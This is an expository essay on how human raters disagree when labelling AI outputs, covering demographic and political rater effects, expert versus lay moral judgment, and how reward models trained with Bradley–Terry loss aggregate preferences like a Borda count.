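The measure d is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. Black raters averaged 3.85 out of 5 and White raters 3.59, a d of 0.30. At that d, a randomly chosen Black rater would score the posts higher than a randomly chosen White rater about 58% of the time. The shares are the squares of the correlations (r), with d converted to r first. They overlap, so they can't be added together.

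Part of the link with racist beliefs is almost circular. One of the posts claims that anti-Black racism isn't a big deal, and someone who expresses a similar view in a questionnaire is unlikely to find the post offensive. The table is also based on averages over five posts, which are easier to predict than a single rating.

In a second study by Sap and colleagues, which was closer to ordinary labelling, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters for each post. People with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower scores. No association with race, gender or politics came close to statistical significance, although the smaller sample made them harder to detect.

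Politics also divides raters more reliably than demographics in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, which uses about 82,000 ratings of 1,264 political images by 5,575 American adults. One check was to split each group's raters in half at random and calculate the gap between groups on every image once with each half. The two sets of gaps had a correlation of 0.74 for Democrats and Republicans, but only 0.27 for age and 0.20 for gender. The correlation for age may be low partly because each age group could have only seven to ten raters per image. The gender gap ran one way for 76% of images about guns and the opposite way for 78% of images about LGBTQ+ issues, so an average over all topics would hide much of it.

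A classifier that saw only the images could predict with 79% accuracy which ones would divide liberals from conservatives. For demographic groups, its accuracy was between 50% and 58%, where guessing gives 50%. Adding information about individual raters raised this to 69% for age and 62% for gender. Demographic gaps therefore exist in these data but are faint, and being able to predict a gap between groups does not mean being able to predict what one person thinks.

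Giving a model each rater's demographics tests more directly whether they help predict that individual's labels. Xu and Jurgens cite Orlikowski and colleagues (2023), who found that this may improve predictions only to a limited extent. The result fits PluriHarms, where raters' traits explained little of the variance in harm ratings. Xu and Jurgens also cite Davani and colleagues, who found that moral values influenced judgements of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background did.

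### Who finds a chatbot unsafe?

Most datasets have too few raters per item to compare groups properly. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) has far more. Its raters judged conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In one part of the dataset, 123 raters in the United States each judged the same 350 conversations. In the other, 173 raters in the United States and India shared 990 conversations, and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings. If a rater answered yes to any of a list of questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, the conversation counted as unsafe for that rater.

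Everyone judged the same 350 conversations, so a gap between groups can't come from differences in what each group saw. But Aroyo and colleagues aimed for only ten people in each combination of three age groups and four ethnic groups, and one unusual rater can noticeably shift the average of ten. They also acknowledge that they can't fully separate sincere disagreement from error. After they removed 19 raters for poor work, about 60% of the remaining ratings were "safe" and 33% "unsafe". The raters' majority differed from in-house safety experts on 34% of the conversations. In most of these cases, an expert had called the conversation unsafe and the majority had not.

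*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) appears to analyse the same data, with 252 raters and about 101,000 rater-conversation pairs. Neither race nor gender had a clear effect alone, but some combinations did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to find conversations unsafe, while East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to do so. Age had a strong effect, though the paper contradicts itself on whether older or younger raters were stricter.

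A developer who compared only men with women, or only one ethnic group with another, would have missed these differences. But finer divisions leave fewer people in each group. Indigenous raters with no more than a high-school education were an estimated 3.12 times as likely as White raters to report unsafe content, with a 95% interval of 0.79 to 15.71. There were only ten Indigenous raters altogether.

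It is hard to tell from this analysis how much demographics predict ratings. A statistical model given only the rater and conversation for each rating accounted for 58.8% of the variance. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised the figure to 60.4%. Demographics could explain more than this increase of 1.6 percentage points, because the first model had already attributed any demographic differences to individual raters. The paper also reports that the added variables account for 28% by themselves, but this overstates how much demographics explain, because it includes the phase of collection, and the last phase had a higher proportion of unsafe conversations.

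### Preferences in 75 countries

PRISM, the dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues searched for contradictory ratings, was built mainly to study how preferences vary between people. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited English-speaking crowdworkers online. The British and American samples roughly matched census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. Participants described their backgrounds and values, then held up to six conversations on subjects they chose, including personal or controversial ones. Up to four of 21 language models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100.

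People's backgrounds had some effect on what they discussed. Kirk and colleagues tested for associations between identity and topic, and about 11% were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary people discussed gender more than men did, and older people discussed elections more than younger people did. Most topics still attracted a mixture of people. One cluster of prompts asking whether God exists came from seven religious and seven irreligious participants.

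The ranking of the models also varied by region. Llama-7B fell seven places among participants in Asia, and Mistral-7B rose seven places among those in Africa. However, random samples of 100 people also produced unstable rankings, so some of this movement may be chance. Some may also come from the questions people asked, which differed between regions.

Individuals differed a great deal, whatever the groups' averages. Participants in the American sample chose even the most popular model only 45% of the time when it appeared beside up to three others.

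A small gap between groups can also result from the responses raters are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, argues that existing methods of collecting preferences miss some of them. Suppose a user asks how to plan a funeral and every response is secular. A devout rater and an atheist may both choose the clearest response and appear to agree, because neither saw a response that would have divided them. The paper calls for datasets that represent such differences, but it doesn't recommend that a model satisfy every preference it learns.

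### Disagreement among similar people

Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, tried to match raters closely to the people whose comments they judged. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and hired three raters for each dialect. Each rater had to be a national of the dialect's country, born there and still living there. Each group had two men and one woman, all aged between 20 and 31.

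These similar raters still split 34% of the time on whether a comment was sexist. One Moroccan rater called 33% of the comments sexist and another called 55% sexist. That 22-point gap is larger than the gap of about 15 points between the Moroccan and Egyptian majority labels.

The differences were also fairly stable. When Bazaid and Zubiaga repeated 96 comments, raters gave the same answer as before 93.4% of the time on average. Any two raters of the same dialect agreed about 77.3% of the time. The formula from the previous section for the share of disagreement that reflects stable differences between people gives

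(0.934 − 0.773) / (1 − 0.773) = 0.71

So if the repeated comments were typical, about 71% of the disagreement came from lasting differences between people of the same nationality and generation. Knowing that a rater was a young Moroccan would not have revealed which side of these disputes they took.

The study can't show whether culture matters, because each group judged only comments in its own dialect. The Moroccan comments may have been more sexist, or the Moroccan raters may have been stricter. Selecting raters by nationality and birthplace may also have reduced disagreement. Bazaid and Zubiaga added these requirements after a pilot in which some participants' answers differed markedly from the others'.

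### Does a balanced panel represent people's views?

If groups predict little about individuals, a developer can balance a panel by race, age and gender and still leave out common views. For example, if 60% of a group finds a joke offensive, a rater picked at random from that group has a 40% chance of disagreeing with the majority.

A panel that matches the census can still lean heavily to one political side. Sap and colleagues recruited for racial and political diversity, yet 59% of the participants in their larger study were liberal and 29% conservative. Politics predicted offensiveness scores better than race or gender did, but a developer who doesn't ask raters about their politics can't detect such an imbalance.

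One remedy is to recruit raters by attitude, but the strongest predictor in that study was racist belief, and few developers would want to recruit people with racist beliefs to judge racist posts. Another is to model each rater from their own past judgements, as Li and colleagues did with PluriHarms. This avoids stereotyping people by group, but it needs many ratings from each person and can't represent anyone who has never been a rater.

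Demographic balance among raters still has a purpose. People affected by a system have a claim to be counted even if their background doesn't predict their opinions, and a developer needs to hear from enough members of a group to check whether a rule treats that group badly.

### Small gaps with large effects

A group difference that says little about individuals can still determine which content a company removes. In the example of older and younger raters, age accounted for 4% of the variance in individual answers. Suppose a majority vote of a panel decides whether to remove jokes of this kind:

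| Panel | Jokes removed by an older panel | Jokes removed by a younger panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 rater | 60% | 40% |
| 5 raters | 68% | 32% |
| 101 raters | 98% | 2% |

Individual differences within each group largely cancel out in a big panel, but the difference between the groups remains. Adding raters therefore makes each panel's verdict more reliable, but also makes it depend almost entirely on which group the developer hired. A gap in average scores also makes the verdict depend on the group when the scores are near a fixed threshold. If a site removed posts that averaged more than 3.7 out of 5, a post that averaged 3.85 from Black raters and 3.59 from White raters would be removed if Black raters scored it and stay up if White raters did.

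Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to simulate panels drawn from the American sample. They let each panel select its favourite model, then measured how highly different people had rated that model. Panels of 100 men tended to choose models that the population liked less than those chosen by representative panels. Panels of 100 White people did slightly better than representative ones for the population as a whole but worse for people who were not White, which the overall average would not have shown.

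Moderation tools may already reflect some raters' views more than others'. Sap and colleagues tested Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, on anti-Black language. Its scores matched the ratings of people with more racist beliefs better than those of people with less racist beliefs.

### Beyond English-speaking crowdworkers

Most of this evidence comes from paid online workers in the United States. Whether someone is liberal or conservative, and how they score on a scale of racist beliefs designed for Americans, may predict much less about their ratings in countries with different political and ethnic divisions.

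PRISM is broader, but its participants all spoke English and were disproportionately White, Western and educated. English-speaking crowdworkers in Kenya and Chile may have more in common with each other than with many of their neighbours, so PRISM may understate cultural differences. DICES includes raters in India, but its later phase used different conversations and recruited only in the United States. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* reports that South Asian raters reacted more strongly than White raters in that phase. The change from the earlier phase may partly reflect where the South Asian raters lived.

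The Arabic study gives one example of what English-language work can miss. Bazaid and Zubiaga examined 89 comments that GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose language model, had called sexist but that most raters, and two models trained on the raters' labels, had not. Thirty-five of them gave religious or modesty advice, such as telling women that the hijab is an obligation, and all three local raters had judged 23 of those 35 not sexist. The judgments of nine young adults can't establish what Saudis, Egyptians and Moroccans think about such advice. To find out whether the three communities differ on what counts as sexist, researchers would need many more raters from each country to judge the same comments.

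## On contested ethical questions, should experts or lay people decide the label?

The nine raters in the Arabic study qualified by nationality, birthplace and residence. A developer who doubts their judgments about modesty advice might turn to someone who knows more, but people can know more about a contested question in several ways.

A domain expert has studied a field such as medicine or law. A psychiatrist may know which replies tend to keep a suicidal person talking, and a lawyer may know whether a court would treat a message as a threat. Moral philosophers know the arguments and might notice that a reason for lying to a dying man would also justify lying to a healthy one. People affected by a harm have experience that these experts may lack. Someone who used to self-harm might see that a reply meant to reassure her would have felt dismissive.

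### Can anyone be an expert in morality?

Peter Singer argued in a 1972 article, *Moral Experts*, that some people can be experts on moral questions. Many philosophers at the time thought their job was to analyse moral language and that they had no special claim to say what was right. Singer replied that someone who understands moral concepts, can spot a bad argument, and has time to gather facts and think should reach sound conclusions more often than someone without these advantages. He thought moral philosophers often had them.

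Part of this argument applies to anyone with enough time, and it does not depend on philosophers having private access to moral truth. A rater who works through hundreds of comparisons for an hourly wage has little chance to gather facts or think. A developer persuaded by Singer could therefore start by paying lay raters to spend half an hour on each hard case.

Singer's view does count against treating the most popular answer as the correct one. *Discerning What Matters* (2025), a study of moral competence in language models, compares ethics with mathematics. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to maths questions would repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that multiplication always makes numbers bigger, so it would not be good at maths. Similarly, predicting how most raters would label a moral question does not show that a model can reason about it.

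Archard (2011), in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, disagreed with Singer but also rejected four common objections to moral expertise, including the extreme disagreement among philosophers and the lack of a clear way to identify an expert. His own objection is that philosophers ultimately anchor their theories in common-sense morality, the basic principles that ordinary people already know and live by. If a theory implied that torturing children for fun was acceptable, most philosophers would reject it. This weakens the comparison with mathematics, where a proof can show that nearly everyone is wrong about multiplication, because contradicting nearly everyone's firm moral judgements counts against a moral theory.

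The philosopher John-Stewart Gordon rejected Archard's argument in *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts!* (2014). One difficulty for Archard is that common-sense principles conflict. Raters who all value honesty and kindness can still disagree about what to tell the dying father, and someone has to work out which principle should give way. Archard allows that philosophers may have limited expertise, since only they can fully develop a set of moral judgements, but he thinks autonomy and democracy give philosophers reasons not to want others to defer to them.

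Users of a model trained on philosophers' labels would be deferring heavily to philosophers, because they would receive answers shaped by the philosophers' verdicts without seeing the arguments. Philosophers could instead write the best case for each side and give both to the raters, who would be free to reject them.

### How could a developer identify a moral expert?

A patient who knows nothing about surgery can still ask how many of a surgeon's patients survived, but a developer has no comparable record for judging a philosopher's moral advice. If a philosopher recommends telling a dying father the truth and the family later regrets it, whether their regret shows that the advice was wrong is another moral question. Recommendations from other philosophers help only if the developer already knows which philosophers to trust. Archard may be right that this doesn't disprove the existence of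 moral experts, but it makes them hard for a developer to identify.

Outsiders can at least test whether irrelevant details change an expert's verdicts. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman showed moral dilemmas in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. Some dilemmas were about whether to save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one person, or by pushing someone into its path. The order affected the philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's, and also influenced which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

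In a 2015 follow-up study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that order effects were no smaller among philosophers who reported expertise on the issue or a stable prior opinion. Making participants pause and consider other versions of the case didn't reduce the effects either. These were brief puzzles, so philosophers may still be better than others at building an argument or finding relevant facts. But raters also judge short cases quickly, and the experiments give little reason to expect philosophers' verdicts on such cases to be more stable than lay people's.

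Philosophers also disagree with each other, so the choice of philosopher partly determines the answers. An early program called MedEthEx learned from the judgements of a single medical ethicist, who scored possible actions against four duties, including respect for a patient's autonomy. According to *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025), the program needed one definitive answer for each case and could not learn from two trainers who disagreed. At best, it could approximate what that ethicist would have advised.

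### Expert and crowd labels compared

Researchers who compare expert and lay labels use the word "expert" loosely. In an early comparison from 2016, Zeerak Waseem gave tweets to crowdworkers and to experts, who were feminist and anti-racism activists. The crowdworkers were more likely to call a tweet hate speech. Classifiers trained on the activists' labels performed better, perhaps only because the activists applied a more consistent standard, which is easier to learn.

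The "domain experts" in Jo and Wojcieszak (2025), *MetaHarm*, were ten students of communication and digital media. They learned a scheme of six kinds of harm and used it to label 19,422 YouTube videos, most of which only one student saw. Where several students labelled the same video, they agreed 87% of the time on addictive harms but 59% of the time on hate and harassment. The addictive category includes online gameplay, which students can easily recognise once they are trained on the scheme, but their agreement doesn't show that gameplay is harmful.

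In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had crowdworkers and three experts judge 200 text conversations in which one person shared a personal problem and another offered support. The judges answered up to nine questions about each conversation, from a pool of 21. Median agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.33 between the crowd and the experts. The crowd gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions.

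In one conversation, the supporter wrote, "we all wish things were different". The experts thought this dismissed the other person's feelings by treating her problem as something everyone has. One crowdworker agreed, but three others thought it validated her emotions, encouraged her to say more, or showed understanding. Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers give credit for good intentions while experts judge the words against a definition.

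The experts agreed most when they had something definite to look for in the text. Their median kappa was 0.76 on whether a reply tried to explore the person's experiences, which usually means asking a question, but 0.29 on whether it communicated an understanding of those experiences. Much of their advantage therefore seems to come from applying a definition consistently. That helps a developer who has already settled on a definition of empathy, but it doesn't show that the definition is right.

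### When psychiatrists disagree

Psychiatrists have a stronger claim to expertise, and the stakes are higher when they judge replies to people in crisis. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 replies from four language models to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction. After a 90-minute training session, each psychiatrist scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors.

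The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and by a common convention anything below 0.40 is poor. Agreement was lowest on boundaries, or how clearly a reply acknowledged the limits of an AI system. Psychiatrist C gave a high score only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and so gave 92% of the replies a 2. Psychiatrist A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy, and gave scores of 3, 4 and 5.

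A simpler scale wouldn't have helped. In *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support* (2026), three experts rated AI replies on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted 1 and 2 as inadequate and anything higher as adequate. By that rule, expert A would pass every reply on boundaries and expert C would fail at least 92% of them.

Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists and concluded that they had different clinical philosophies. Psychiatrist A looked first for anything that could hurt the user. Psychiatrist B also worried about replies so cold that the user would close the chat and not try again. Psychiatrist C emphasised cultural context and how little information an AI system has about the person it is answering. The researchers argue that averaging these judgements produces a standard that none of the three holds, and that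 further discussion would only force someone to abandon a defensible position.

Better questions could still narrow the dispute. All three psychiatrists could probably agree on whether a reply says it comes from an AI, even though they would disagree about whether it should. The developer would then know exactly what they disagreed about.

The low correlations also partly reflect differences in how strictly raters score. As with the PluriHarms ratings, these differences can hide agreement about which replies are better. Asking raters to compare replies, as RLHF does, would remove that part of the disagreement. On boundaries, however, C gave nearly every reply the same score, so C's ratings rarely rank one reply above another.

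Jafari and colleagues report that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm, but by their own figures it was slightly greater for replies that might reinforce hallucinations. The psychiatrists' scores differed from their average by 0.60 points for replies about suicidal thoughts and 0.46 for ADHD, a real but modest gap. The researchers also say that C's high harm scores fit a strict outlook, but they describe high scores as meaning more harm in one place and less harm in another. If 5 was the best score, as their description of the rubric says, C thought the replies were fairly harmless.

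None of the psychiatrists rated a reply twice, so the study can't measure how consistent each was. But A gave a higher score than C in 52% of comparisons and a lower one in only 15%, which is hard to explain by random error. Three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, are too small and narrow a sample to show how much the profession disagrees, but their ratings do show that hiring qualified people doesn't guarantee a single answer. A developer who had hired only A or only C would not have seen this disagreement.

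### What affected people know

In some of the conversations that Kumar and colleagues studied, the people who had asked for support rated the replies themselves. On six of nine questions, such as whether a reply made them feel understood or cared for, the crowd's ratings were closer to theirs than the experts' ratings were. The median kappa for these questions was 0.33 for the crowd and 0.11 for the experts.

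Kumar and colleagues warn that the people seeking support and the crowd may both have scored generously out of politeness. Weighted kappa can't rule this out, because it falls when one rater is stricter than another. If a support-seeker gives five replies scores of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and an expert gives them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the two rank the replies identically but have a kappa of only 0.5. Comparing rankings would show whether the experts had misjudged which replies made people feel understood or had merely given lower scores.

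The person who received a reply knows best how it made her feel, but she may be a worse judge of whether it helped her. Psychiatrist A pointed out that telling someone they are doing fine could feel supportive and still delay treatment for years.

Affected people can also predict harms that others would miss, so Coyne argues that a panel meant to detect harms should be diverse, which is different from matching the population. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a random panel of five will include one of its members only about 10% of the time. A developer who wants that group's knowledge has to recruit its members deliberately. The panel needs several of them, because they may disagree with each other as much as the raters who judged slurs reclaimed by their own communities.

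### Advice that sounds expert

If lay people could reliably recognise good moral advice, a developer would not need to identify moral experts. Several studies appear to support relying on lay judgment, because they ask people to rate advice from AI systems. *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from the Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Participants rated the model's advice higher on qualities such as trustworthiness and correctness.

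Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, included people with more relevant training. They took 20 dilemmas from the same column and had an older model, GPT-4, answer them after seeing one example of Appiah's writing. People who didn't know the source chose the model's advice as more useful 57% of the time, with rates of 60% for online participants, 51% for business students and 56% for a panel of academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. Only 11 of these experts made direct comparisons, and the uncertainty range is roughly 34% to 75%, so the result is weak evidence of which advice the experts preferred.

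These ratings measure perceived expertise. Someone who asks for moral advice usually doesn't know the answer, so she has to judge the advice partly by its confidence, warmth and clarity. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that their participants judged the substance of the advice together with its delivery. In their larger experiment with 642 people, participants chose the model's advice 54% of the time when they didn't know its source, but 47% when they did. The advice was identical, so something other than its quality changed their choices.

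A similar dispute concerns an earlier study, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. The 299 American adults in the study preferred GPT-4's moral reasoning to that of undergraduates. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to the model's style.

If raters prefer replies that sound wise, that preference does more harm in training than in a survey, because RLHF will make the language model sound wiser whether or not its advice improves. Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* cites research showing that people are more likely to follow advisers they see as experts, so a model trained this way could also be more persuasive when it is wrong.

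### Dividing the question

One obvious compromise is for experts to establish the facts and likely consequences, and for the public to decide how much each consequence matters. Suppose a user writes that she cuts herself, isn't ready to stop, and wants to know how to look after the wounds. One reply explains basic wound care and encourages her to talk to someone she trusts. Another declines to answer and gives her the number of a crisis line. A rater who has to say which reply is less harmful is answering several questions at once:

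| Question | Who can help to answer it | How to check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the wound-care advice medically sound? | Clinicians | Medical guidelines and trials |
| Would declining make her stop asking for help? | Clinicians and people who have self-harmed | Follow-up studies of users |
| How much risk to some users is acceptable in order to help others? | The public, including the people affected | No outcome can settle it, so the procedure has to be fair |

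Clinicians might expect the wound-care reply to prevent 40 serious infections among 1,000 such users but lead five of them to delay treatment for self-harm. If a representative panel decides that one delay is as bad as five infections, the five delays count as 25 infections. That is fewer than the 40 prevented, so the model should answer, a conclusion that requires both the clinicians' estimates and the panel's judgment.

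If another group of clinicians expects 20 delays, the same weights make those delays count as much as 100 infections, and the model should decline. The experts' estimate has reversed the answer even though the public's values are the same. Such differences are likely, because the consequences of a reply are hard to predict. Jafari and colleagues cite an analysis in which clinicians' judgements of suicide risk were only slightly better than chance. The clinicians should therefore give the panel a range, and the panel should say what it would want the model to do at each end.

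Values also affect which consequences the experts count. Psychiatrist B would include users who close the chat because a reply felt cold, while Psychiatrist A did not mark replies down for missing a chance to engage. Both might overlook the humiliation of asking for help and receiving a standard refusal. People who have self-harmed could add missing consequences before the clinicians start estimating. They should also have a say in the weights, because they bear most of the risk.

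This procedure is too slow for individual labels, but it could produce a rule for a type of request, which raters could apply to thousands of replies. For cases where experts still disagree, Jafari and colleagues recommend human review or more conservative behaviour from the model. Human review is reasonable if someone qualified is available in time. "Conservative" is harder to interpret, because refusing to answer avoids giving dangerous advice but could lead the user to stop asking for help. The panel should choose between those risks, and a developer who makes refusal the default takes that choice away from it.

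## Which voting rule does a standard reward model apply?

Developers usually fit one reward model to the pooled comparisons, and few preference labels go to a panel that decides how much each consequence should count. Fitting one model settles every disagreement between raters by a definite rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this rule is the Borda count.

In a Borda election, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival that a voter places below it. Suppose five raters rank three responses to the same prompt:

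| Number of raters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |

Suppose three raters rank three responses in the order A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. If a response gets two points for each first place and one for each second, B wins with 7 points, against 6 for A and 2 for C. But three of the five raters prefer A to B, and three prefer A to C, so A is the Condorcet winner, the option that a majority prefers to each other option. A reward model fitted to these raters' comparisons still gives B the highest score. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same rankings, with colours instead of responses, and calls the outcome counterintuitive.

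B wins because of how far apart the raters place A and B. Three raters put A one place above B, which gives A a three-point advantage, but two raters put B two places above A, which gives B a four-point advantage. Borda count in effect treats the number of responses between A and B as a measure of how strongly a rater prefers one to the other. Without C, all five raters would place A and B one place apart, and A would win by three points to two.

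### How the loss produces a Borda count

The proof starts from each response's total win rate, W. A response's win rate against one rival is the share of raters who prefer it to that rival, and W is the sum of these shares over all its rivals. In the example, A's total is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, B's is 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4, and C's is 0.4 + 0 = 0.4. Multiplying each total by five, the number of raters, gives the response's Borda points.

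Siththaranjan and colleagues use the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss plus a small penalty, (λ/2) times the sum of the squared scores. The penalty stops a response that wins every comparison from getting an infinite score. When the loss is at its minimum, its derivative with respect to each score is zero. For a response a with score r_a, this gives

λr_a + Σ σ(r_a − r_c) = W_a

where the sum runs over all the rivals c. Each term in the sum is the probability, according to the fitted scores, that a rater prefers a to that rival. With λ at zero, the equation therefore means that the predicted total win rate of every response equals its actual total.

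Adding σ(r_a − r_a), which is ½, to both sides makes the sum run over every response, including a itself:

G(r_a) = W_a + ½, where G(t) = λt + Σ σ(t − r_c)

G is the same function for every response, and it always increases with t because σ does. A response with a higher total win rate must therefore have a higher score, as the theorem states. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the short argument without λ and traces the central equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Bradley and Terry later rediscovered the equation. Those early versions assumed a single set of true strengths generated all the results. The theorem about raters doesn't need that assumption, so it applies even when the raters want different things.

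Solving the equations for the five raters, with λ at zero and C's score fixed at 0, gives A a score of 1.24 and B a score of 1.55. The fitted model then makes these predictions:

| Comparison | Actual share of raters | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 60% | 42% |
| A preferred to C | 60% | 78% |
| B preferred to C | 100% | 82% |

The model's prediction for every pair is wrong, but its total for each option is right. For example, A's actual and predicted figures both add up to 120%. The model wrongly predicts that most raters prefer B to A, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not correct this error.

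Reinforcement learning then magnifies it. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the trained model produces B about 21 times as often as A. If the developer had never shown raters C, the model would have produced A about 58 times as often as B, as in the earlier result.

### What the theorem assumes

Siththaranjan and colleagues assume unlimited data, an equal chance of comparing any two responses, and a score for each response that training can set freely. Their result also depends on keeping the raters' individual labels. Halpern and colleagues point out that the model instead applies the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, if a developer takes a majority vote on each pair before training. Under this rule A comes first. Two developers with the same raters, responses and loss can therefore train their models towards different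 answers if only one of them takes majority votes first.

When there are only two responses, the Borda count and majority rule always agree, because each response's total win rate is its share of the vote. Many preference datasets contain just two responses per prompt, but the difference between the rules can still matter for them because a reward model learns from thousands of prompts and gives similar responses similar scores. A long, cautious answer is therefore in effect compared with many other kinds of answer. The theorem doesn't cover this situation exactly, and it is uncertain how closely large reward models follow a Borda count.

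Small simulations provide some evidence that a standard reward model closely follows the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues gave each option a number between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their number to everyone, while options from 0.8 upwards were worth twice their number to half of the population and nothing to the rest. These divisive options had the highest average value, but the learned scores closely followed the Borda count, which puts them at about the middle of the ranking.

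Real reward models can't set each score freely, because the same parameters determine all of them. This can break even the guarantee that a response everyone prefers gets a higher score. Suppose a very simple reward model scores responses as w × warmth + d × detail, so that training can adjust only w and d. For 60% of raters, each point of warmth is worth 3 and each point of detail −2. For the other 40%, warmth is worth −2 and detail 3. The raters judge three pairs equally often:

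| How the first response differs from the second | Raters who prefer the first |
|---|---|
| 5 points warmer | 60% |
| 1 point more detailed | 40% |
| 0.1 points warmer and 0.1 points more detailed | 100% |

The best fit is roughly w = 0.09 and d = −0.20. The model therefore scores the first response in the last pair slightly below the second, even though every rater prefers the first. The two responses are so alike that this pair barely affects the loss, so the other pairs largely determine w and d.

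*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a general proof by Ge and colleagues (2024) that Bradley–Terry training with linear scores can reverse a unanimous preference, and can also fail to find a ranking that majorities support on every pair. Their proof likewise uses two almost identical responses, so such a mistake may do users little harm. Still, a developer can't assume that a real reward model has all the good properties of the Borda count.

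### Who chooses the rivals?

Unlike an election, which has a public list of candidates, RLHF uses candidates generated by a language model, and the developer's sampling settings affect how often each kind appears. If the developer draws responses independently but some are more common than others, the fitted scores rank each response by its chance of beating a randomly drawn rival, so common rivals affect the ranking more.

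In the five-rater example, suppose A and B are equally common and C makes up a share s of the responses. If comparisons between identical responses count as ties, A's average win rate is 0.55 + 0.05s and B's is 0.45 + 0.55s. A comes first when s is below 20% and B comes first when it is above, even though the raters' opinions are the same in both cases.

Paraphrases can easily move a response across such a threshold. If a developer samples nine versions of A, nine of B and two of C, A wins. If the 20 responses are instead seven versions of A, seven of B and six of C, B wins. Procaccia and colleagues, whose work Halpern and colleagues summarise, proved that standard Bradley–Terry training is sensitive to near-copies. Their remedy gives less weight to responses that have many close neighbours. But someone still has to define "close", and two answers that look almost identical to a programmer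 may differ in a way that matters to a rater.

A second round of labelling can also reverse the result of the first. After the first round, the model in the example produces mostly B, occasionally A and almost never C. If the developer then samples new responses from this model and asks the same raters to compare them, nearly every informative comparison is between A and B, and A wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) credits Dai and Fleisig with emphasising that this process differs from ordinary voting because the model changes while the developer is still collecting data.

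In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) measured how often sampling could affect a Borda ranking. They used 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and treated the possible answers to each question as rival options. Sampling some options more often than others could change the ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the winner for 136 (9%). In half of the cases where the ranking could change, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to change it.

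For one question, 5,101 people were asked how likely they were to consider an electric car for their next purchase. With even sampling, the Borda winner was an answer that ranked only second or third among Republicans, among Democrats and among people who leaned towards neither party. A moderate change in sampling produced a different winner.

These results are less alarming than the individual examples, because no change in sampling altered the ranking for four questions out of five. They are also indirect evidence about chatbots, because Shirali and colleagues inferred how much each political group valued each answer from how many of its members chose it. Raters in RLHF compare whole responses and may differ in more ways than party.

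All of this assumes that the two responses in a pair are drawn independently. If a developer instead pairs good responses with other good responses, a response's win rate depends partly on which responses it was compared with. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove that RLHF's worst-case loss of average benefit to users then has no limit.

### A large benefit to a minority

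Average benefit differs from a vote because it counts how much each person gains or loses. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a company whose chatbot helps American students apply to college. The company asks its users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from low-income families. Most users come from richer families and would rather see something else, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This is slightly more convenient for the richer students, but poorer students may not find out how they could afford college.

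Suppose 80% of users are from richer families, for whom information about the grant wastes a little time and so has a value of −1. For the other 20%, it has a value of 50. The average value per user is 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 1 = 9.2, so including it is much better on average. But 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out. If the chatbot starts out equally likely to mention the grant or leave it out, and the penalty weight is 0.1, then after full training it would mention the grant less than once in 10,000 answers.

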